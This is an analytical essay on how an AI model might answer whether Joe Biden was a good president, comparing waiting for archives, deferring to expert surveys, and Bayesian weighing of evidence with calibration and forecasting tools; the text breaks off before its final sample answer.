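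C-SPAN postponed its 2025 survey of historians ranking presidents. It explained that running the survey as a former president returned to office would turn it "from historical analysis to punditry". Biden would presumably have received his first C-SPAN rank that year.

C-SPAN's decision to delay its 2025 ranking of presidents supports waiting less than it seems to. C-SPAN surveyed historians and published Trump's rank in 2021, within months of the end of his first term, so it evidently doesn't object to early verdicts in general. It delayed the new ranking because of the risk that respondents would be voting on a sitting president. The delay also did little harm, because nobody needed a new ranking in 2025 to make a decision.

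### What the premises cover

The three premises apply very unevenly to the four kinds of claim that make up a verdict.

| Premise | What happened | What caused it | How significant it was | Whether it was good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significance depends on later events | Does not apply | Applies to effects still to come | Applies fully | Applies if "good" means good results |
| Key records are closed | Applies to private events, such as advice from aides | Applies to why officials acted | Hardly applies | Applies if "good" means deciding well |
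| Judges have a stake | Hardly applies where anyone can check | Applies somewhat | Applies somewhat | Applies fully |

None of this gives a model a reason to withhold the date of a signature or an inflation figure. Economists estimate the American Rescue Plan's effect on inflation from prices, payments and comparisons with other countries. That evidence is already public, so people who wait to judge the effect are waiting for better economic analysis, and the closed memos that open in 2037 will add very little.

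The last column depends on what the user means by "good". If a good president is one who made sound decisions with what he knew, later events are irrelevant, and hindsight can distort the judgement. The historian C. V. Wedgwood observed that once we know the end of a story, we can't recapture what it was like to know only the beginning (quoted in The New York Review of Books). But the closed records matter more by that standard, because they show what the president knew.

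The premises also don't justify withholding hedged verdicts. Someone in Prague in 1618 could not have known that a thirty-year war had begun, but could reasonably have said that a long war was likely. A speaker who calls an outcome likely doesn't claim to know it. To rule out hedged verdicts, a defender of waiting needs a further claim, perhaps that users remember the verdict and forget the hedge. That may be true, but neither Danto nor the Presidential Records Act supports it.

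### Replies from people who would not wait

Schlesinger had several answers for critics who said he had written too soon. In a 1965 speech, which WNYC's *Arthur M. Schlesinger Jr. Defends His Account of JFK's Administration* (2012) summarizes, he argued that no book is ever definitive. He wanted to save what people still remembered vividly. He also thought early publication was fairer to the people in the story, because they could give their own version while they were still alive. His essay "On the Writing of Contemporary History", in The Atlantic's March 1967 issue, adds that as history speeds up, the present becomes the past sooner. If so, a waiting period that suited the nineteenth century may be too long now.

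Schlesinger's own stories about witnesses, several of which are recorded in *Conversation with Arthur M. Schlesinger, Jr* (Bonfield, 1980), support him only in part. A week after her husband's assassination, Jacqueline Kennedy gave the journalist Theodore White the romantic picture of his presidency that became known as Camelot. When Schlesinger interviewed her some months later, he found her much closer to "honest remembering". Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, had for years described a 1941 meeting about freezing Japanese assets and could still picture Cordell Hull in the room. Acheson's secretary checked the records in the 1960s and found that Hull had been away from Washington, recovering from an illness.

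A witness may be unreliable a week after an event and again 25 years later. The best time to interview them is probably in between, and someone still has to check their answers against documents. Schlesinger treated such interviews as supplementary evidence.

A defender of waiting can accept nearly all of this. Schlesinger makes a good case for collecting testimony and writing histories early, but a chatbot answering a question about Biden can't interview his chief of staff and isn't writing a history. Schlesinger's point about fairness also applies less well to a chatbot, since the people it judges in a private conversation never see the judgement and can't reply.

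The historian Nils Gilman doubts that historians will ever reach the verdict we are supposed to wait for. His essay, in China Heritage's *America — History Can’t Judge & It Certainly Won’t Absolve* (2025), draws on the intellectual historian Martin Jay, who traces the phrase "history will judge" to the religious idea of a Last Judgement. God could judge once, from outside time, but historians work while events are still unfolding, and they disagree with one another. Gilman's example is the "Lost Cause" account of the American Civil War, which portrayed the Confederacy as noble and has gained and lost acceptance as politics changed. He concludes that people who leave judgement to posterity are handing off their own responsibility.

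Gilman is a fierce opponent of the Trump administration, and a defender of waiting could fairly reply that he has a stake. His argument also proves less than he wants, because even if no verdict is final, one made with access to the papers may still be much better than one made without it. The charge of shirking responsibility fits a citizen better than a chatbot, which can withhold its verdict and let the user judge. Whether withholding a verdict is neutral is a separate question.

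The practical objection, that some decisions can't wait, is harder to answer. Americans will elect another president before anyone has a right to request Biden's papers, and they will hold three presidential elections before January 2037. Officials who face the next recession will have to choose the size of a relief bill using whatever evidence about the American Rescue Plan exists then.

A defender of waiting can say that these people need answers to narrower questions, such as how much the spending raised prices, and that a model can answer those without giving an overall verdict. That works well enough in December 2026, when Biden isn't running for office, but it would have worked badly in early June 2024, when he was running and voters had to decide whether he had been a good enough president to re-elect.

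### When the wait would end

The simplest rule would be to wait until a set date. If a model waited for the 12-year restrictions to lapse, it could judge George W. Bush now, Obama from January 2029, Trump's first term from January 2033 and Biden from January 2037. This rule has some merit because it is clear and treats both parties alike.

But scholars can still disagree after the records open. Devereaux describes a 2023 article by the historian Joseph Stieb on why the United States invaded Iraq. Twenty years after the invasion, and two years after the restrictions on Bush's records had lapsed, scholars were still divided into two schools. One holds that the administration believed it was countering a real threat, and the other that it wanted to extend American dominance in the region. Some relevant papers are surely still secret, so someone could argue for waiting longer, but it is hard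 to see which document would settle the dispute.

A model could instead wait until experts agree, however long that takes, but this can also fail badly. In 1948, some seventy years after Reconstruction ended, many historians still thought it had been a mistake. An observer who waited until then to adopt their view would have done so shortly before the profession abandoned it. Opinion can also get worse before it improves. American Heritage's *Revising the Twentieth Century* describes the revulsion that followed each of the century's great struggles, such as the later American belief that entering the First World War had been madness. In a piece published in 2007, Schlesinger wrote of "ever-changing prisms" that keep putting old questions in a new light. He meant this as praise for the subject, but it also suggests that historians may never reach a final consensus.

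A better rule would tie each wait to evidence that is expected to arrive. For Biden's condition late in his term, that evidence is his aides' papers and testimony. For his semiconductor programme, it is whether the factories open and stay open. For inflation, it is better studies, though these have no due date. But no expected evidence would settle whether the jobs were worth the higher prices, so a model that answers "it is too early to say" misleads the user by implying that some later year will be the right time to judge.

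Under this rule, a model would answer the question "Was Joe Biden a good president?" roughly as follows:

> It is too early for a sound overall verdict on Biden's presidency. He signed a $1.9 trillion relief law in March 2021, and annual inflation peaked at 9.1% in June 2022, but economists still disagree about how much of that inflation the law caused. The long-run importance of his energy and semiconductor programmes depends on how much of them survives. The public can't request his White House papers until January 2030, and the confidential advice he received may stay closed until 2037. Those papers could change our understanding of how he made decisions and how well he was able to do the job. Even then, the verdict will depend partly on how you weigh things like employment against prices.

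That answer is much better than a refusal, because the user learns what is missing and when it might turn up. But someone who asks this question in 2026 probably knows that historians haven't finished and wants to hear what scholars think of Biden so far. The answer leaves out that they have ranked him twice, 19th and 14th of 45 presidents.

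## The case for relying on early expert opinion

On the early-expert view, a model should put those two rankings near the start of its answer. Scholars haven't settled on a verdict, but their views so far are still evidence, much as a doctor's first opinion is evidence before the test results come back. The model should report the experts' current views, say how firm they are, and revise its answer when those views change.

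The argument depends mainly on what experts know. A specialist on the presidency can compare Biden's record in Congress with those of dozens of earlier presidents, which most adults can't do. A model's raw training data is a poor substitute for that knowledge, because it contains far more commentary than scholarship. A claim may appear in it thousands of times only because it was popular or a campaign paid to spread it.

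Following experts should also keep the developer's preferences out of the answer. If a model forms its own verdict, its developer's training choices will influence that verdict, whether or not the developer intended it. Users can look up a verdict that comes from outside the company.

This protection is only partial, because someone has to decide who counts as an expert. A model that followed the 2024 Presidential Greatness survey would place Biden in the top third of presidents, and one that followed PragerU's would place him last. A developer would need to publish a rule for choosing experts, settle it before seeing what those experts say about any particular president, and apply it to both parties.

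### How much evidence and how much agreement

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, has long had to report unsettled expert opinion. It rates the evidence and the agreement separately. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) told the panel's authors to rate evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and to rate agreement as low, medium or high.

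If the evidence is robust and agreement is high, authors also state a probability or a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". If only one of these conditions holds, they do so when they can. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only their ratings of evidence and agreement. The IPCC's *Technical Summary* for its sixth assessment still uses this calibrated language.

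Experts can disagree when they have plenty of evidence, and agree when they have very little. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors US democracy, published a good example of each in *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), which reports a July 2026 survey of 568 political scientists.

The survey asked respondents which of four descriptions best fits the US political system; 55% chose free and fair elections with moderate checks on power, and 41% chose unfair, tilted elections with weak checks. They disagreed this much despite having eighteen months of evidence from Trump's second term, including court rulings, executive orders and election results. More evidence of the same kind might not reduce the disagreement much, because it is probably partly about where "moderate" ends and "weak" begins.

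The survey also asked about *Trump v. Slaughter*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision that overturned a 1935 precedent and let presidents remove the heads of independent agencies. Nine in ten of the experts called it a threat to democracy, though they had had little time to see how presidents would use the new power. They agreed less about the size of the threat, which only 48% called serious or extraordinary.

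Under the IPCC guidance, authors who know the direction of an effect but not its size should give their confidence in the direction and explain why they don't expect the opposite. A model could describe the inflation of 2021 and 2022 this way. The economists all estimate that pandemic support raised prices, but their estimates of how much differ widely.

Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. On the IPCC's scale, that phrase means a probability between 33% and 66%, which is a definite claim. A chatbot that calls a question "fifty-fifty" because nobody has studied it makes the same mistake.

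### Why 154 scholars may count as five

Groups of experts tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, according to the same guidance, which suggests that members write down their own assessments before they talk. Scholars who answer a survey do so separately, but they have read many of the same books and newspapers, and most of them vote the same way, so when one is wrong, the others are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

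Statisticians can correct for this by converting *n* experts with correlated errors into a smaller number of independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two experts. It is 0 if knowing one expert's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if they all make exactly the same error. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each expert's error has variance σ², the average of *n* independent opinions has an error variance of σ²/*n*. With correlation *r*, the variance rises to σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Dividing σ² by this variance gives the number of independent opinions that would be equally accurate.

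Suppose that *r* is 0.2 for the 154 scholars who answered the 2024 Presidential Greatness survey. Then 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* is 1 + 153 × 0.2 = 31.6, and 154 / 31.6 is about 4.9, so the panel would be worth roughly five independent opinions.

The value of 0.2 is only an assumption for illustration. Nobody can measure *r* for a ranking of presidents, because an error is a distance from the right answer, and nobody has the right answer. Other values give very different results:

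| Number of experts | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 154 | 17.8 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| 568 | 19.4 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

At *r* = 0.2, going from 10 experts to 154 adds little more than one independent opinion, and going from 154 to 568 adds almost nothing. No panel can be worth more than 1/*r* independent opinions, which is 5 here.

Finding experts who make different mistakes helps much more. Suppose the 154 scholars belonged to two camps of 77, with a correlation of 0.2 inside each camp and none between them. Each camp would be worth 4.8 independent opinions and the whole panel 9.5, nearly double the original figure. A model should therefore give more weight to agreement between Republican and Democratic scholars than to agreement among a large majority of scholars from one party.

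### The committee that dates recessions

A committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organization, decides when US recessions begin and end. The committee dates from 1978, and people widely treat its decisions as official. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The NBER also lists the monthly figures the committee consults, such as employment, real income and industrial production.

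The committee's published criteria leave room for judgement. It has no fixed rule for weighting the figures, and an extreme result on one criterion can partly make up for a weak result on another. The committee called the collapse of early 2020 a recession, even though it lasted only two months, because the drop was so deep and widespread.

The committee announces a date only when it has no doubt that the economy has turned, and it allows time for the statistical agencies to revise their data. For the six recessions since 1980, it announced the start 4 to 12 months after it occurred (median 7) and the end 8 to 21 months after it occurred (median 15). In 1991 and 2020, the recession was over by the time the committee announced that it had begun.

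The committee takes a long time to announce dates, but it has never changed one afterward. Its caution partly explains that record, and the committee itself would have to decide that a date was wrong, but few expert bodies can match it.

NBER's work helps with one small part of the Biden question. Early figures showed US output falling in the first two quarters of 2022, and many commentators announced a recession, since the press often defines one as two consecutive quarters of decline. NBER doesn't accept that definition because it ignores the depth of the decline and relies on a single measure. As of October 2025, NBER listed no recession after the one that ended in April 2020, nine months before Biden took office, and a model can report this without waiting for historians.

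### Expert ratings of US democracy

Political scientists who rate the health of US democracy have a harder task than the NBER's economists, because they disagree about what democracy requires, much of their evidence is conduct that no agency measures, and they have political preferences of their own. They also publish sooner. Bright Line Watch's experts gave US democracy an average of 67 out of 100 in November 2024 and 55 the following February, within weeks of Trump's return to office. The average fell to a low of 53 in April 2025 and rose to 60 by July 2026. Bright Line Watch (2026) surveyed another 492 political scientists in October, shortly before the midterm elections, and describes the recent trend as a partial rebound.

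V-Dem, a research project that collects ratings of countries from scholars and other experts, also reported a steep decline in its 2026 results. The US score on its Liberal Democracy Index fell 24% in a year, and the country dropped from 20th to 51st of 179. Bright Line Watch's average fell about 13% over roughly the same period, from 67 to 58. The two scales measure different things, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that experts agree more about the direction of the change than about its size. *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy in 2025* (Wike, 2026) counts three indices that show a decline. If the people behind them follow the same news, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their results independently.

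Some political scientists distrust ratings of this kind. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2023) looked at indicators that researchers can count, such as how well incumbents do in elections. They found little evidence that democracy had declined worldwide over the previous decade, although expert ratings showed that it had. They considered whether the experts were biased, for instance because they had absorbed a general gloom about democracy, or whether leaders had turned to subtler methods that don't show up in the counts. Little and Meng couldn't rule out a major decline that only expert judgement can detect, but they thought the existing evidence didn't justify claiming one.

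Freedom House, which rates political freedom around the world and had recorded its gradual decline over 17 years, replied in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*. The paper reasonably attributes the disagreement to the range of indicators each side used. A government can frighten judges and broadcasters without closing a court or killing a journalist, and the counts would stay the same. Counting also requires some judgement, since someone has to decide whether a journalist was killed because of her work.

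Another reply, *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, tests for bias with Bright Line Watch's own data. Experts were no more pessimistic than others if they answered its surveys more often, had also rated countries for V-Dem, or spoke out about US democracy on Twitter. The reply includes the caveat that this isn't a direct test. Comparing political scientists with one another wouldn't reveal a pessimistic bias if nearly all of them shared it.

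Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, tried to connect the two approaches by mapping countable indicators onto expert scores. Little and Meng, the original critics, said in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that they had wanted to start a debate about measurement, not to settle how global democracy had changed.

Their criticism applies only partly to the latest US ratings. It concerned a worldwide trend that ended before Trump's second term, and one country's ratings can fall sharply while the world average stays stable. But Bright Line Watch has found that its own experts were somewhat pessimistic in past surveys. They gave bad events higher probabilities than the outcomes justified, so it now adjusts their forecasts downwards. It can't correct the ratings in the same way, because no later event shows whether 60 was the right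 score.

Not all the experts are pessimistic. The political scientist Frances Lee had predicted that the 2026 midterms would follow the normal pattern. In Sides and Lee (2026), *What the midterm showed about American democracy*, she said after the vote that she had been "too cautious" in her optimism. One election doesn't settle the matter, but a model that reported only the average of 60 would leave out views like hers. It would do better to report the average with its date, how divided the experts are, and countable facts such as turnout and whether the losers conceded.

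### Who answers the surveys

Critics of expert surveys often say that respondents are self-selected and lean heavily to one side politically. Both criticisms apply to the 2024 Presidential Greatness survey. Most of the invited scholars didn't answer, probably including those who think ranking presidents is silly, and few of those who did were Republicans.

Frequent respondents to Bright Line Watch are no more pessimistic than occasional ones, which is mildly reassuring about self-selection. Occasional respondents are probably more like people who never answer than frequent respondents are. This is still a guess, because the data don't include people who never answer.

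The political imbalance is harder to excuse. Biden's rank drops noticeably when experts from the two parties are weighted equally, though a one-sided panel can still be right. Bright Line Watch's readers can't make this correction because the group doesn't collect demographic data, in order to protect its experts' anonymity.

A model can partly address this by reporting the views of each party's scholars separately and giving most weight to the points they agree on. It can also rely on experts mainly for the parts of a verdict that their training covers. Economists know much more than a retired saver about whether the American Rescue Plan raised prices, but they have no special authority on whether the jobs were worth the higher prices, even when many of them agree.

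### What scholars and the public say about Biden

Scholars' early opinion of Biden was fairly warm. The 2024 survey gave him 62.7 points out of 100, and the University of Houston notes that Obama received only 58.2 when he first appeared in the series in 2015. The public has been much cooler. The November 2026 poll in which 5% of adults ranked Biden first was a Politico poll of 2,000 people, which ran online from 7 to 10 November, just after Democrats had won both chambers of Congress. Mesa reports enough of the results to work out each president's approximate average position, where 1 is best and 4 is worst:

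| President | Public: ranked first | Public: ranked last | Public: average position | Scholars' rank (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | 51% | 8% | 1.9 | 7th |
| George W. Bush | 16% | 7% | 2.4 | 32nd |
| Trump | 28% | 52% | 2.9 | 45th |
| Biden | 5% | 34% | 2.9 | 14th |

The 5% figure exaggerates how badly Biden did because it counts only the people who ranked him first. Trump had more than five times as many first places, yet their average positions are about the same because many more people put Trump last. Biden also had to compete with Obama for the same admirers. Among moderate Democrats, 76% put Obama first and 46% put Biden second.

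The poll measures how adults compare four presidents now. Todd Belt, who directs a political management program at George Washington University, told Newsweek that many Democrats blame Biden for Kamala Harris's defeat because he left the race too late. The scholars' survey recorded how specialists rated Biden's greatness after almost three years in office, before he left the race and Harris lost.

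So we can't attribute the difference between the two results to expertise alone, because scholars might also have rated Biden lower if they had answered in November 2026. A model should use the poll to tell a user what Americans think of Biden, and the survey to say what scholars thought of him in late 2023. It shouldn't average the two, because the result wouldn't describe either group's opinion.

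A model that followed the early-expert view would answer the question "Was Joe Biden a good president?" roughly like this:

Scholars' early opinion of Biden is favorable overall, but it is unsettled and somewhat out of date. They ranked him 19th of 45 presidents in 2022 and 14th in late 2023. In the second survey they split by party, with Democrats ranking him 13th and Republicans 30th, and far more Democrats than Republicans took part. Both surveys came before his June 2024 debate and his withdrawal from the race, so later ones may rate him lower. Economists' estimates suggest that pandemic spending raised inflation, but they differ on how much. The public rates him lower than the scholars did. In a November 2026 poll, 5% of adults ranked him the best of the four most recent presidents and 34% the worst.

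A user can check every sentence of that answer, and it leaves little room for the developer's own opinion of Biden. But the most recent scholarly ranking in it is from December 2023. Much public evidence about his presidency has appeared since then, and a model that only follows experts can't use that evidence in its verdict until the experts have given their assessment.

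## The case for weighing the evidence directly

Historians will eventually judge Biden from his record, his papers and the effects of his policies. On the direct-evidence view, a model that already has some of this evidence can give a provisional verdict before they do. Expert opinion still counts as evidence, and is often the best available, but the model can also use evidence that emerged after the scholars' surveys.

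No consensus could form if every scholar waited for one before judging, so judging without a consensus isn't a mistake in itself. That doesn't oblige a chatbot to be among the first to judge.

Users also learn more from a provisional verdict than from no verdict, provided its stated uncertainty is accurate. Someone who always says 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A well-calibrated judge who gives claims a probability of 0.75 can expect to score 0.19, but a judge who says 0.9 about claims that come true only 60% of the time will score 0.33.

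US intelligence analysts judge recent events every day, because officials can't wait for archives to open. *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires analysts to deliver their judgements in time for officials to act on them and forbids them to avoid hard questions for fear of being wrong. The comparison with a chatbot is imperfect, since most people who ask one about Biden in 2026 have no decision to make.

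### Starting from similar cases

"Biden was a good president" is too vague for this method, so the model has to use the related forecast that historians surveyed in 2046 will rank him in the top half of presidents.

The method starts with a base rate, which is how often similar claims have been true in the past. For the claim that a president ranks in the top half of all presidents, 0.5 is a natural starting point, or prior, because half of them do by definition.

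The next step is to update the prior with Bayes' rule, which is simplest to use with odds (the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false):

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. Evidence with a ratio above 1 supports the claim, and evidence with a ratio of 1 is irrelevant to it.

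Suppose the evidence is that Siena's scholars ranked Biden in the top half in his second year. Siena has early and later ranks for six presidents, from Reagan to Trump. Four were in the top half both times, and two were in the bottom half both times. Six cases are too few to show that early ranks always predict which half a president ends up in. Pierre-Simon Laplace's common correction for tiny samples adds two imaginary presidents to each group, one who started in the top half and one who started in the bottom half. With this correction, an estimated 5/6 of presidents who finish in the top half started in the top half, compared with 1/4 of those who finish in the bottom half. Dividing 5/6 by 1/4 gives a likelihood ratio of 3.3, or roughly 3.

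The update is then:

- the prior of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1;
- multiplying by 3 gives odds of 3 to 1;
- odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 3/4, or 0.75.

The result is rough. Adding half an imaginary case of each kind is equally defensible and gives a ratio of 5.4 and a probability of 0.84.

### Counting each source once

A model that searches for scholars' opinions of Biden might find five news articles reporting that scholars rank him in the top third of presidents. If it starts at even odds and treats each article as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, it multiplies the odds by 3 five times and reaches 243 to 1, a probability of 0.996.

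That near-certainty is an error if all five articles report the same survey. The ratio for the second article should measure how much more probable that article is if the claim is true than if it is false, given that the model has already read the first. Journalists would have reported the survey's result whether or not historians in 2046 will agree with it, so the ratio for each extra article is 1 and the probability stays at about 0.75.

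Many reports are only partly independent of earlier ones. A later survey includes some new people and new thinking, but its respondents have read the earlier results. If four further reports each have a likelihood ratio of 1.2, the odds rise from 3 to about 6.2, and the probability rises from 0.75 to 0.86.

To avoid double counting, a model has to trace each report to its origin, such as a survey, a document or a witness, and count the origins. Sometimes it can't do this. Five newspapers may each quote an unnamed aide about Biden's health, and only the reporters know whether it was the same aide. The cautious assumption is that the accounts share many of their sources.

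### Probability and the amount of evidence

Suppose one coin has come up heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, while a second coin is visibly bent and nobody has tossed it. A sensible person might give heads a probability of 0.5 for both. If each coin then comes up heads three times in a row, the probability for the first coin barely changes, but the probability for the bent coin rises to 0.8 under Laplace's correction. The initial 0.5 doesn't show this difference, so a model should also report how much evidence is behind its figure.

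ICD 203 separates likelihood from confidence. Analysts express likelihood with fixed terms tied to ranges, such as "roughly even chance" for 45–55%, "likely" for 55–80% and "very likely" for 80–95%. They may also state their confidence in the basis for a judgement, which depends on things like the quantity and quality of their sources. They must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

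According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs, which proved badly wrong, used confidence language without explaining what it meant. In 2004 Congress required reviews of whether analysts properly express their uncertainty, and the first version of ICD 203 followed in 2007.

A writer in The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of intelligence assessments objects that the percentages in ICD 203 require more precision than anyone has about human behavior, and that analysts rarely use them. The objection about precision seems overstated, since most of the ranges are 15 or 25 points wide. The lack of use is more worrying, because a standard that trained professionals mostly ignore may not work in a chatbot either. Fixed terms can also confuse readers, because similar terms cover different ranges in different standards. "Roughly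 even chance" covers ten points in ICD 203, while the climate panel's "about as likely as not" covers 33. A model can avoid this confusion by giving the number.

Under the directive, analysts should also separate information from assumptions, explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones, and name developments that would change it. For Biden, a model might write that its estimate would rise if the semiconductor factories open and stay open, and fall if his aides' papers show that he was often unable to work. Naming these developments in advance makes it harder to explain away bad news later and gives the user something to check.

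### When a change of opinion is predictable

A model that expects new evidence should already have an opinion about what the evidence will probably show. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen turned this idea into the reflection principle, which he proposed in 1984. It states that if you learned that your future credence in a claim would be *r*, your credence now should be *r*:

*P*<sub>now</sub>(*A* | *P*<sub>later</sub>(*A*) = *r*) = *r*

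You don't usually know what your future credence will be, so today's credence must equal the average of the credences you might hold later, weighted by how probable each one is.

For example, suppose a model is assessing the claim that Biden's advisers warned him in early 2021 that the American Rescue Plan risked high inflation. It assigns a 40% chance that the papers due to open in 2037 contain a clear warning, which would raise its credence to 0.95, and a 60% chance that they contain none, which would lower it to 0.2. Its credence today should be the weighted average, 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.5. If it reports 0.3 instead, its own estimates imply that its credence will rise by 0.2 on average, and it has no good reason to wait until 2037 to make that change.

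The model can expect its credence to move a long way, up or down, but it can't expect it to rise on average. For someone who updates by Bayes' rule, this follows from probability theory, since the probability of a claim is the weighted average of its probabilities given each possible result. Van Fraassen's principle goes further by requiring people to trust their future opinions however they come to hold them.

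If a model can predict that further evidence will raise or lower a president's reputation, it should adjust its estimate now. Justin Vaughn, who co-directs the Presidential Greatness survey, told The Washington Times (2025) that he expected Biden to drop from 14th. His reasons were the debate, Biden's forced departure from the race, Trump's victory, the pardon of Biden's son Hunter and a largely invisible last year in office. All of this is already public, so a model can take it into account before a new survey is done. If it expects that survey to rank Biden lower, it should not report 14th as its best estimate.

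The principle fails when the expected change doesn't come from learning. Van Fraassen (1995) notes that his critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew the sirens' song would make him want to steer onto the rocks. Ulysses had no reason to adopt that opinion early, and he had his crew tie him to the mast. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, says the original principle is about learning, or favorable changes in belief more generally. Forgetting and growing more partisan aren't favorable changes.

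Former presidents often become more popular, as the political scientist Costas Panagopoulos told Mesa. When Gallup asked Americans how they expected history to judge Trump, his net rating was −32 when he left office in 2021 and −4 four years later, according to The Washington Times. Some of that rise may reflect a fair comparison with what came next. But if people mostly forgot what had annoyed them, the rise is not evidence that his first term was better than it seemed.

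The pattern isn't dependable anyway. In CNN polling that Madison365 reports, Biden's favorability was 33% when he left office and has since fallen further.

Changes in values are the hardest case. Suppose a historian in 1948 had foreseen that the profession would come to admire Reconstruction, and Grant for enforcing it. She should have raised her own opinion of Grant at once if she thought her successors would understand justice better than her colleagues did, but not if she thought they would merely have different tastes. Most people today would say the later historians learned something, but we can't use the reflection principle to determine which changes in values are improvements.

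### A formula for what historians will say

These exceptions matter because a forecast of what historians will say about Biden is easy to confuse with a judgement of whether he was a good president. The two can differ widely, as the best-known attempt to predict presidential rankings shows.

Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist at the University of California, Davis, has worked since 1981 on an equation that predicts how highly experts rate each president. In its settled form, it has six variables. Simonton (2018), in *Personal and Situational Factors Predicting Greatness Ratings of US Presidents*, lists the weights from each version, including these:

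| Variable | 1986 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Years in office | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Years as a wartime president | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Major scandal | −0.40 | −0.35 |
| Intellectual Brilliance | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| War hero | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Assassinated in office | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Share of variance explained | 82% | 77% |

The weights are standardized, so in the 2006 version, a president who served one standard deviation longer than average has a predicted rating 0.55 standard deviations higher, if the other variables are equal.

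Five of the variables are fairly simple to look up. To measure Intellectual Brilliance, a research team took descriptions of each president from reference works and removed everything that identified him, and other people then ticked the adjectives that applied to each anonymous profile. *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance* (Simonton, 2018) reports that the trait combines intelligence with wide interests, curiosity and inventiveness, and that estimates of IQ don't predict ratings nearly as well. Leaving Intellectual Brilliance out of the 1986 equation lowers the share of variance explained from 82% to 77%.

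Simonton's equation still leaves large errors despite its 77% fit. If the errors are roughly normal, it typically misses a president's rank on a list of 45 by about five places, even for the presidents he used to fit it. Reusing a president's early Siena rank has missed by about four.

The fit probably also overstates how good the equation is. Simonton examined about 300 possible predictors and had fewer than 40 presidents. With those numbers, the best of 300 meaningless, unrelated variables would usually explain more than a fifth of the variance by luck. He guarded against this by keeping only variables that worked on three separate surveys, and he has since repeated the result on several more. But these surveys rate mostly the same presidents, and their results agree almost perfectly, so treating them as independent confirmations is double counting. Only new presidents provide a fresh test,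 and one takes office only every few years.

Other researchers have proposed different predictors. Simonton replied to several of them in the 1990s and maintains that no other variable improves the prediction once his six are included. The political scientists Jill Curry and Irwin Morris found in 2010 that economic growth did improve it. Henderson and Gochenour (2012), in *War and Presidential Greatness*, then added the share of the population who died fighting on the president's side. This share strongly predicted C-SPAN's scores, and growth mattered less once it was included. The number of war years had no significant effect in either study.

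Henderson and Gochenour conclude that historians reward presidents for deadly wars and give them little credit for avoiding one, as Martin Van Buren did on the Canadian border, but their result doesn't firmly establish this. They attributed the deaths of the Revolutionary War to George Washington, though it ended before his presidency, but didn't attribute those of the Second World War to Eisenhower, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary. Great crises also produce both deaths and achievements, so historians may be rewarding Lincoln for ending slavery and preserving the Union rather than for the size of the war. There are too few presidents for a regression to separate these explanations reliably.

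Whichever version is right, the equation predicts ratings, not merit. It raises William McKinley's predicted rating because an assassin killed him in 1901, which has no bearing on whether his tariffs were wise. Simonton's explanation, as the University of Richmond summarizes it, is that historians favor leaders who match a deep-seated image of someone strong, active and good. To test this, he gave students profiles of unnamed leaders, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the experts'. The students knew nothing else about these leaders, so the equation may capture impressions as much as knowledge.

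A forecast of what historians will think is good evidence of merit only if those historians will be well informed and use standards the user shares. That is sometimes a fair assumption, particularly for questions that new documents can settle. A model should still tell the user whether it is forecasting historians' opinion or judging merit itself.

### What this method says about Biden

Biden's early ranks of 19th and 14th average 16.5. Vaughn has given good reasons to expect a fall, though he was talking mainly about the near future. Barbara Perry, a presidential scholar at the University of Virginia, agreed in remarks to Newsweek that the Miller Center republished that the reversals by Biden's successor seem to have upended his legacy in the short run. But she expects history to remember Biden for steadying the country after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol and for his response to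 the pandemic. Vaughn and Perry could both be right if Biden's reputation falls and then recovers, as the elder Bush's did.

The typical shift in Siena's surveys is about four places, so we can make a modest allowance for the expected fall by moving Biden down four, to about 20th or 21st of 45. The largest of the six shifts was 12 places, and allowing 12 places on each side gives a range from about 9th to 33rd. If Biden's shift is drawn from the same distribution as the other six, it has a one in seven chance of being the largest of the seven, so this range should be wide enough about 86% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the six shifts cover only a few years and because moving the center by four places was a judgement.

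Bayes' rule gives a similar answer. Suppose the events Vaughn lists are half as probable for a president who ends up in the top half as for one who doesn't. The odds of a top-half finish then fall from 3:1 to 1.5:1, and the probability falls from 0.75 to 0.6. Nobody can measure that likelihood ratio. A ratio of one third would give a probability of 0.5, and a ratio of 0.8 would give 0.71.

A model using this method would answer "Was Joe Biden a good president?" roughly as follows:

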